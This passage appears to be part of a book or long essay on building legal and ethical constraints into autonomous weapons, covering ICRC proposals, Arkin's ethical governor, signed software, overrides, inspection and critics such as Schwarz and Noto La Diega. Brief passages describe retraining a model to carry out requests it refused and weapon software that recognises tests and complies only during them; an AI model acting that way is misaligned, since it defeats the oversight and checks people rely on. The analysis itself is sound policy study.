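The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) wants to go beyond the September text. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It also supports requirements that the weapon be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. These rules leave very different amounts of work to the engineer:

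| Proposed rule | What engineers can build | What has to come from people |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the area, duration and types of target | A boundary, a timer and a short target list | A judgement that these limits suit this attack |
| Use the weapon only if its effects can be anticipated and limited | Tests, fixed software, a cut-off in unfamiliar conditions | A refusal to launch where nobody has tested it |
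| Attack only objects that are military by nature | A target list with tanks on it and no buses | A check on who is near the tank |
| Never target people | A weapon with no description of a person among its targets | A decision not to add one |
| Hold people accountable | Logs and named approvals | An investigator, and somebody willing to prosecute |

The rule on military objects suits software because a tank is still a military object when it isn't moving. The ICRC contrasts the tank with a civilian bus that has carried soldiers, which becomes a civilian object again once they get off, although it looks the same. A drone that attacks only tanks avoids that problem, but it can still mistake something else for a tank, much as the road drone attacked an ambulance built on a troop carrier's chassis.

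The proposed ban would cover any weapon that targets people, even if its governor recognised surrender better or scored perfectly in tests. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded and surrendering soldiers. Wood would object that the ban also covers the small drone in his command centre example, which would kill fewer civilians than a bomb, so the ban might sometimes lead to more deaths. The ICRC can answer that armies would not limit the drone to the one building where it does better, and nothing in the drone's design guarantees that they would.

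In den Bosch changed the requirement that people understand a weapon. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the revised text would instead ensure that the weapon's use and effects *can* be understood. Engineers can write a clear manual and design a readable screen, but whether a captain has read the relevant part of the manual, such as a section on snow, depends on her training.

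### The state, the commander and the supplier

A finished drone may contain limits set by several parties with different powers. The state may require it to spare hospitals in every war. The commander sets the strip of ground where it can operate for one night and expects to set a different one the next. The company that supplies the recognition software may forbid customers from using it against people, or leave out the function that would let them.

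If all these limits sit in one settings file, anyone allowed to move tonight's strip could also delete the limits protecting hospitals. Arkin's group avoided this by storing the legal limits separately from the mission's orders and applying the two-key rule to any changes to them. The supplier's limit may exist only as a contract clause, which would not prevent the weapon from firing.

In early 2026, the US government pressed Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, to revise its terms of use, which prohibited using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. OpenAI reportedly reached an agreement with the government under which its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where human control was required. The American military kept using Claude during its war with Iran, though that doesn't mean it used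 the model in an autonomous weapon.

OpenAI's condition, as reportedly worded, depends on another rule that requires human control. If that rule is the Pentagon's own policy, the Pentagon can weaken OpenAI's limit by loosening the policy. Anthropic's prohibition doesn't depend on the customer's policy, so it is stronger but also more provocative. Officials can fairly object that voters didn't choose the company to decide how their army fights. But a company isn't obliged to sell every product for every purpose, and it may know better than the buyer how often its model fails.

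A supplier's power also depends on where its software runs. If the model runs in the supplier's data centre, the supplier can monitor some of its use and cut off access. An autonomous drone can't reach a data centre when its communications are jammed, so the model would have to be on board. Once the army has its own copy, the supplier may never learn what the model does, and engineers with access to its parameters could retrain it to carry out requests it used to refuse. The supplier could still sue, or refuse to sell the next version. The dispute was therefore about permission to use a product, and neither company's terms are a built-in constraint like Arkin's governor.

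### Overrides and updates

Some constraints need an override because they will sometimes be wrong. For example, a rule against firing on cemeteries is wrong when mortars are firing from among the graves. If the soldiers under fire have no approved way to override it, they may disable the whole governor.

The number of overrides can indicate whether the constraint still works. If the governor blocks 40 attacks in a month and officers override two of those blocks, an investigator can examine both cases. If they override 38, either the rule is badly written or the officers have stopped taking it seriously, and someone above them should find out which before the next month begins.

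A software update is a less noticeable way to remove a limit. An engineer could lower the governor's certainty threshold from 95% to 60% without changing any rule, and the log would still record that the governor had approved each attack.

Digital signatures make unauthorised changes harder. Whoever approves the software computes a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. When the drone starts, a chip computes the fingerprint again and runs the software only if the signature matches. Changing even one digit of the threshold produces a different fingerprint. A lieutenant with a laptop or an enemy who captures the drone can't run his own version without replacing the chip.

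Requiring updates to be signed protects the constraint from everyone except the holder of the signing key, which in a national army is the government. A parliament could require a second signature from a body outside the defence ministry. That would slow down a bad update, but also an urgent repair, for instance when an enemy has found a paint pattern that makes the drones attack buses. The outside body would need its own engineers on call to tell a bad update from an urgent repair.

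Hardware constraints last longer. If the road drone carries a battery for 20 minutes, no software update will let it search for six hours. If its only sensor detects radar signals, nobody can retrain it to chase people. A governor on a separate circuit board is much easier to remove because the weapon still flies and explodes without it. Designers who worry about removal should therefore prefer limits set by parts the weapon needs to work, although these limits are cruder and reduce its military usefulness more.

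### Selling the drone to someone else

An exported weapon goes to people who didn't choose its constraints. The seller may lock the settings and keep the signing key. But an army will hesitate to buy a drone it can't repair or adapt in wartime without a foreign company's consent. It may insist on having the key, and a competitor may offer a drone that comes with one.

The September text does little to settle who sets the constraints or who can remove them. On 3 September, in den Bosch told delegates he had removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, covered manufacture and other issues. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia would have liked the text to address transfers and the risk of diversion, in which weapons reach someone other than the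 approved buyer.

The ICRC warns that states or armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse weapons that target people. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office has similar fears about criminal organisations. Signed updates won't protect against a group that replaces the computer and keeps the airframe and warhead. The group would need its own recognition software, though, which used to be the difficult part. An exporter could reduce the risk by refusing to sell the source code, or by selling only drones without the hardware to recognise people.

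### Could an outsider check?

An outside observer can't tell whether a constraint is active. If a drone spares a hospital, it may have followed a rule or missed. If it hits one, someone may have deleted the rule, or the drone may have misidentified the building as a barracks. Investigators could learn more from a large pattern of strikes, but only after many people had died.

Inspection could give better evidence. An inspector would send the drone's security chip a random number. The chip would return that number and a fingerprint of the installed software, both signed with a key that never leaves the chip. The random number would prevent the army from replaying an old answer. If the fingerprint matched a version that independent engineers had examined, and nobody had compromised the chip, the inspector would know that this drone contained the approved constraints at that moment.

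An inspector wouldn't need to check every drone. Suppose an army has 10,000 and has removed the constraints from 5% of them. If she picks 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one altered drone is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. But the army would have to let her choose from the whole stock, including drones in a forest near the front. It could also reload the altered software after she left. Missile inspectors have an easier task because building a missile takes longer than copying a file.

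Inspectors could test the drone's behaviour instead of its code, for example by showing it a red cross to see whether it holds fire. But its software could be written to recognise a test and comply only while the test lasts, as the software in some Volkswagen cars did with emissions tests. Varied and unannounced tests would make cheating harder.

All this depends on states letting inspectors in. Turkey stated in September that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. It may have a legitimate reason, because an enemy that learned how a drone recognises tanks could disguise its own. Inspectors could work under secrecy, or compare the software's digital fingerprint with that of the approved version without seeing the code. Somebody both sides trust would still have to read the approved version once, and the September text doesn't create a body to do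 this.

### Removing the limits in wartime

States have dropped limits on their weapons before. In 1936 the leading naval powers confirmed that a submarine should not normally sink a merchant ship before its crew and passengers were safe. Hours after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Germany had also abandoned the rule. The Nuremberg judges found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the law of submarine warfare, but they did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the British and the Americans had fought in a similar way.

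That history weakens the reply that removing constraints leaves a record. The American order was in writing, and no court tried anyone for it. A record helps only if someone is willing to use it, and a government that has disabled constraints on its own drones is unlikely to punish the people who followed its instructions. But states sometimes keep to limits under great pressure. The armies that fought across Europe in the same war had large stocks of poison gas but hardly used it on the battlefield, chiefly because each side expected the other to retaliate.

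Making constraints difficult to remove works best against people lower in the chain of command. Suppose only the ministry can sign new software, and every change requires two days of tests. A frightened captain whose position is under attack tonight would have to fight with the constraints in place. The ministry could still approve their removal next week, but the change would be made on the ground before take-off, so the ministry's record of it would survive even if every drone destroyed its own log. Investigators could later name the official who signed, whereas an oral order to ignore a rule of engagement may leave only conflicting memories.

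The operator's approval is probably the constraint that will be removed first. Many drones could already find and strike a target on their own but wait for a person to press a button. When jamming cuts the link, that wait makes the drone useless, and a commander who is losing ground will want to remove it. In some designs, this only requires changing a single setting. The September definition, as In den Bosch reads it, depends on what a system is capable of doing, so it arguably covers such a drone even while the drone is set to require approval. Under that reading, a legal review would have to examine how the drone behaves without its operator before the army bought it.

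## Does designing ethics into weapons make them too easy to accept?

Some critics think promising an ethical weapon does harm even if the engineering works, because people who would otherwise have refused such weapons accept them, and attacks become easier to order. A parliament may also agree to buy drones because they wait for an operator's approval before firing, and the army may switch off that step two years later, when it already owns 5,000 of them.

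Suppose an army's 100 strikes a year kill 40 civilians, and built-in constraints then halve the deaths per strike. If the army still carries out 100 strikes, 20 civilians die. But if strikes that kill fewer civilians are easier to approve and the army carries out 300 strikes, 60 civilians die. If constraints cut deaths per strike by a share r, total deaths fall only if the number of strikes grows by less than a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − r), which is two in this example. Testing the weapon can't show how many strikes people will order. A higher total wouldn't prove that the constraints did harm, though, because the extra strikes might replace artillery fire or prevent worse attacks.

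### Five arguments against ethics by design

Noto La Diega (2018), in *The Artificial Conscience of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, calls the idea of an artificial conscience a "mere marketing ruse" to make society accept these weapons, and wants states to ban them. His main military example is Arkin's work. Most of his five arguments apply to robots in general.

The first objection rests on the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen's view that the legal and moral points of view exclude each other, so that a lawyer recognises only legal norms and a moralist only moral ones. Noto La Diega treats design as the law of cyberspace and concludes that design, too, should be kept apart from ethics. He adds that a company behaves like an imperial power when it builds one set of values into products it ships worldwide. This objection has little force against Arkin's governor, which encodes the law of war and the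 orders of the military using it. Noto La Diega also asks who would be responsible if an ethical constraint made a weapon break the law, but a constraint that only blocks attacks will rarely do that.

His second, moral argument is that ethics by design is paternalistic, and that designers who steer people towards preset options leave them less sensitive, less skilled and less responsible. The claim about lost skill is more serious than the charge of paternalism. Armies restrict a commander all the time to protect the people she might kill, so restricting her isn't obviously wrong.

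The third argument is political. Unlike legislators, programmers choose values out of public view, often for a few large companies, and voters cannot remove them. Treaties supply some of a weapon's rules, but Noto La Diega is right about details such as the scale of permitted civilian harm in Arkin's simulation, which no legislature voted for.

Only the fourth argument concerns engineering. A machine that must follow many ethical commands on top of its legal and functional ones may receive contradictory instructions and do its main job badly. The European Parliament, for example, recommended that robot designers consider beneficence, justice, dignity, privacy and many other values. Arkin's governor avoids most contradictions by giving prohibitions priority, but it misses some targets as a result.

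The fifth is that ethics is intrinsically human. Noto La Diega draws on David Hume's idea that morality rests on feelings and Mill's idea that desire is the only evidence of what is good. Machines neither feel nor desire. He notes that IBM's Watson did not celebrate when it won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* This is a good reason not to call software a conscience, but it doesn't justify removing software that stops a weapon from firing near a hospital.

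None of the five arguments is about the accusation of marketing, which concerns people's motives and the effect on the public. Noto La Diega supports that accusation mainly with parallels, such as Saudi Arabia granting citizenship to a robot called Sophia. Even if an engineer built a governor in good faith, an arms company could advertise it dishonestly.

He also considers two remedies and rejects both for weapons. One is to leave the moral decision to a person, which full autonomy rules out. The other is to let the machine learn its owner's values. This might suit a car, but he doesn't see whose values a weapon should learn if the decision is whether to kill 600 civilians in order to hit 14 al-Qaeda leaders.

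### When ethics becomes code

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, develops the claim about lost skill in *Silicon Valley Goes to War*. A computer can use only what somebody has turned into data, so designers who want ethical machines look for the parts of ethics they can measure or write as rules. Schwarz argues that people who work with such machines gradually adopt the machines' standards and mistake those parts for all of ethics. A moral question then looks like an engineering problem, with a best answer that better software would find faster. She thinks many decisions in war have no right answer, and that someone still has to make them, feel their weight and take responsibility.

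Schwarz gives Arkin's governor as one example. When it denies permission to fire, its screen shows the operator the denial and a reason, such as the ban on damaging cultural property. The operator gets no warning if the software has mistaken a man laying down his weapon for a lawful target, or if somebody has set the acceptable level of civilian harm too high. Schwarz expects a hurried operator to trust the screen. She cites Missy Cummings's research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it.

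Schwarz's other example is the Moral Machine, a website that collected nearly 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should kill. Verdiesen modelled her proposed research tool for weapons on it. Schwarz objects that counting preferences is not moral reasoning, though she acknowledges that the Moral Machine researchers told policymakers not to simply follow the results.

In a chapter for Bächle and Bareis's (2025) *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Schwarz describes another change, this one in whose suffering counts. She criticises an argument by Massimiliano Cappuccio, Galliott and a colleague that armies should replace soldiers with autonomous weapons. Its premises are that only beings with a conscience can suffer trauma from an order to kill, and that it is ethically imperative to minimise such trauma. Schwarz observes that the problem then becomes what killing does to the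 killer, rather than the killing itself. Sparing soldiers trauma is a real benefit, but the argument by itself would support using the weapon just as strongly if it killed twice as many civilians.

Schwarz accepts that rules are part of military ethics, so her case against the governor depends on whether it displaces the other parts. Nobody seems to have measured whether it does. Soldiers in the brigade in Iraq reported less misconduct after an hour or so of discussion, which supports her view that ethics takes practice, but an army can hold such discussions and also install a governor. Researchers could show two groups of officers the same recorded missions and give only one group a governor, set up to miss some unlawful attacks. If that group caught fewer of those attacks than the other, the governor would be doing the damage she expects.

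### Cold violence

Arkin hopes that machines will commit fewer crimes because they feel no rage or fear. Renic and Schwarz reply in *Crimes of Dispassion* that people committed some of the worst crimes in history coldly and systematically. They take three conditions for such killing from the psychologist Herbert Kelman. An authority approves the violence, so the people who carry it out no longer regard it as their own decision. The work becomes a routine of small tasks, and the killers come to see their victims as members of a category. Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons strengthen all three conditions, because operators defer to the computer, many people each handle one step, and the target is a statistical pattern.

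Renic and Schwarz give examples from several wars. British forces in the Boer War counted a weekly "bag" of killed, wounded and captured. In Vietnam the Americans measured progress by body count, and defined the enemy so broadly that anyone in a conical hat might be included. The American drone programme began with claims that it targeted confirmed, top-level terrorists, but its standards slipped as strikes became routine. Barack Obama later said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms.

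They do not equate autonomous weapons with genocide. They accept that armies need systems and that human soldiers constantly fall short, but they object that an autonomous weapon lacks even the capacity to recognise when it should relent.

That claim is about machines, and it is true of present ones. The claims about approval, routine and slipping standards are about institutions. All the historical evidence concerns these institutional claims, and none of it involves autonomous weapons. It shows that armies can kill systematically with a human being in every position, which also weakens the hope that a human operator would prevent such killing, but it doesn't show that autonomy makes it more likely. Renic and Schwarz add in a note that dehumanisation in the drone programme was mainly a matter of policy, and that many accounts of the strikes themselves describe intimacy and psychological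 strain.

Built-in constraints could make an institution either more or less restrained in choosing targets. If changing the list of permitted targets requires two signatures, the standard is less likely to loosen unnoticed from "senior commander" to "man of military age". But once a defence ministry has signed off on a change, all 5,000 drones in a fleet can adopt the new standard overnight, with no pilots to object.

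### The engineer who could refuse

In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021), Jai Galliott, the co-author of minimally-just AI, and the philosopher John Forge argue about whether anyone should work on such weapons at all.

Galliott thinks people with the skill to make weapons safer have a duty to use it. If careful designers withdraw, a less reputable manufacturer may take over, and nobody will build weapons that abort a strike when they recognise a red cross. He compares a blanket prohibition to the treaty that bans tear gas in warfare. He thinks that treaty may lead soldiers to use lethal force unnecessarily.

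Forge would ban all weapons research. He thinks it is wrong to provide the means to harm people without good reason to believe that this will prevent at least as much harm. A factory that built T-34 tanks to fight Nazi Germany had such a reason. The tank's designers couldn't have one, because a design remains usable after its first purpose has ended, and Soviet forces later used T-34s to suppress uprisings in East Germany and Hungary. Galliott replies that cars kill people too, and we regulate them instead of giving them up. Forge answers that weapons, unlike cars, are made to kill.

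Suppose the road drone's manufacturer asks an engineer to design the abort command, and will hire someone else if she refuses. On Forge's view, she should refuse anyway. She would be answerable for providing a means to kill but not for harm she failed to prevent, so the fact that someone else would do the work doesn't count against refusing. Galliott would tell her to stay and build the command well. He even suggests that a designer can be wrong to refuse work that everyone else has sanctioned, though he also wants manufacturers to let engineers turn down certain projects without fear of reprimand.

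Galliott's advice to stay depends on how much the engineer can influence the design. If her replacement would build an equally good command, or her manager has already decided to leave it out, staying protects nobody. She can then reasonably decide by asking what she is willing to take part in, which is closer to Forge's view. But if she really is the better engineer, her replacement's drone will kill people she might have protected, and Forge's view offers them little.

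The abort command also fits Forge's argument poorly, because a part that only stops attacks is hardly a means of harm. But if the drone would fail its legal review without the command, her safeguard becomes a means of harm by helping to put the weapon into service. Galliott agrees with the critics that autonomous weapons could make force easier to use, but he expects some of that force to do good. He writes that states often stay out of humanitarian crises for fear of casualties, and that autonomous weapons may help them overcome this reluctance.

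### Do people accept a weapon because it is "ethical"?

For the critics' causal claim to hold, ethical design must make people expect fewer wrongful deaths, that expectation must make them accept the weapon, and their acceptance must lead to more use of force. Most of the research concerns the second step.

People start out wary of fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026, *Beyond Killer Robots*) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Across all six uses combined, the best predictor of support was a belief that AI in general is beneficial, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. Contrary to what the researchers expected, respondents who saw more risks in AI were also more supportive. These are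 correlations, and the six uses differed in lethality and human control, not in whether the weapon had ethical limits.

*Civilian casualties and public support for military action* reports four survey experiments in the United States and Britain, in which respondents read about Western military action with varying numbers of civilian deaths. Higher death tolls consistently reduced support, though the effects were moderate. Arai and Matsumoto (2023), in *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems*, also found that civilian casualties strongly influenced whether people would use autonomous weapons. They had expected a general reluctance to use such weapons but found the opposite tendency. When they told respondents that an autonomous drone was even slightly less likely than a remote-controlled one to misidentify its target, support shifted quickly towards the autonomous drone.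 Mentioning that a commander would be responsible had no such demonstrable effect.

In the Australian survey by Boshuijzen-van Burken and her colleagues, most opponents of autonomous strike technologies made an exception for ones that outperform humans, so a believable promise of fewer mistakes would probably win a good deal of support, though it wouldn't persuade everyone. Herzog's *Too Brutal for War* (2026) describes an American experiment that randomly varied a strike's expected civilian casualties, effectiveness and weapon type. Casualties mattered most, but respondents also relied heavily on fixed views about types of weapon.

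Researchers disagree about how far to trust such experiments. In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Charli Carpenter complained that Michael Horowitz had tested only conditions that favour the weapons, such as saving soldiers' lives, and had left out civilian deaths and malfunctioning robots. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), on the same blog, Horowitz denied any bias and pointed out that a simple question about autonomous weapons mixes people's views on autonomy with their views on weapons. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* adds that most experiments have used American respondents and often "terrorist" targets, which may inflate approval.

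Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing how people judge the same weapon with and without an ethical governor. The nearest is probably *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022), a survey experiment on how the public's judgement depends on how countries use drones and whether they limit strikes alone or with other countries. Those limits are policies that a government can adopt with any drone.

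Researchers could easily test directly whether an ethics label makes people more willing to accept a weapon. They could give everyone the same description of a drone, including its expected civilian deaths, and tell half of them that it contains an "ethical governor". Since the expected deaths are the same, any difference in support would come from the label. If true support were 50% without the label and 55% with it, the researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

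There is even less evidence about soldiers. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) found that military personnel, veterans and people with family in the military opposed such weapons more strongly than the general public did, and that active-duty troops opposed them most. The survey is old, and it doesn't show whether built-in constraints would have changed their minds.

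On the last step, the book *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* observes that arguments about drones making leaders too willing to go to war have rested largely on anecdote. Obama's remark is also an anecdote, though he was unusually well placed to know. Ethical design could plausibly lead to more use of force, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Guided bombs and the Geneva Conventions

Defenders can reply that the same objection applies to guided bombs and the law of war. A guided bomb kills fewer bystanders per strike but may tempt leaders to strike more often, and the law of war makes some killing respectable. If that were reason enough to reject an ethical governor, it would also justify returning to unguided bombs and lawless war, which hardly anyone wants.

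The reply works against anyone who thinks that reducing harm is bad only because it invites use. Such a critic has to show that the harm from extra strikes outweighs the lives saved in each strike. But the comparison with guided bombs also supports part of the critics' case. "Precise" means that the bomb lands close to its aim point, but many people take it to mean that the bomb will hit the right person. "Ethical" is even easier to misunderstand, because it seems to judge the whole attack, including the reasons for the war, which no governor can assess.

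The comparison with the law is weaker. No company sells the Geneva Conventions as a feature of its product, and the preamble to Additional Protocol I states that nothing in the Protocol authorises aggression. The law also leaves the judgement to people, whereas a governor takes over part of it, and Schwarz objects to that. But she can't object to fixed rules as such. She and Renic value the law of war because human judgement has so often failed to restrain soldiers.

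A ministry could avoid much of the danger in the word "ethical" by using a plainer one. It could call the governor "attack-blocking software" and publish its error rate. Noto La Diega mentions a useful precedent, a 2016 British standard on the ethical design of robots, which includes a warning that following it does not guarantee compliance with the law and is no defence against liability. The ministry could also publish the number of strikes alongside the deaths per strike, so that voters could see whether the army was using force more often.
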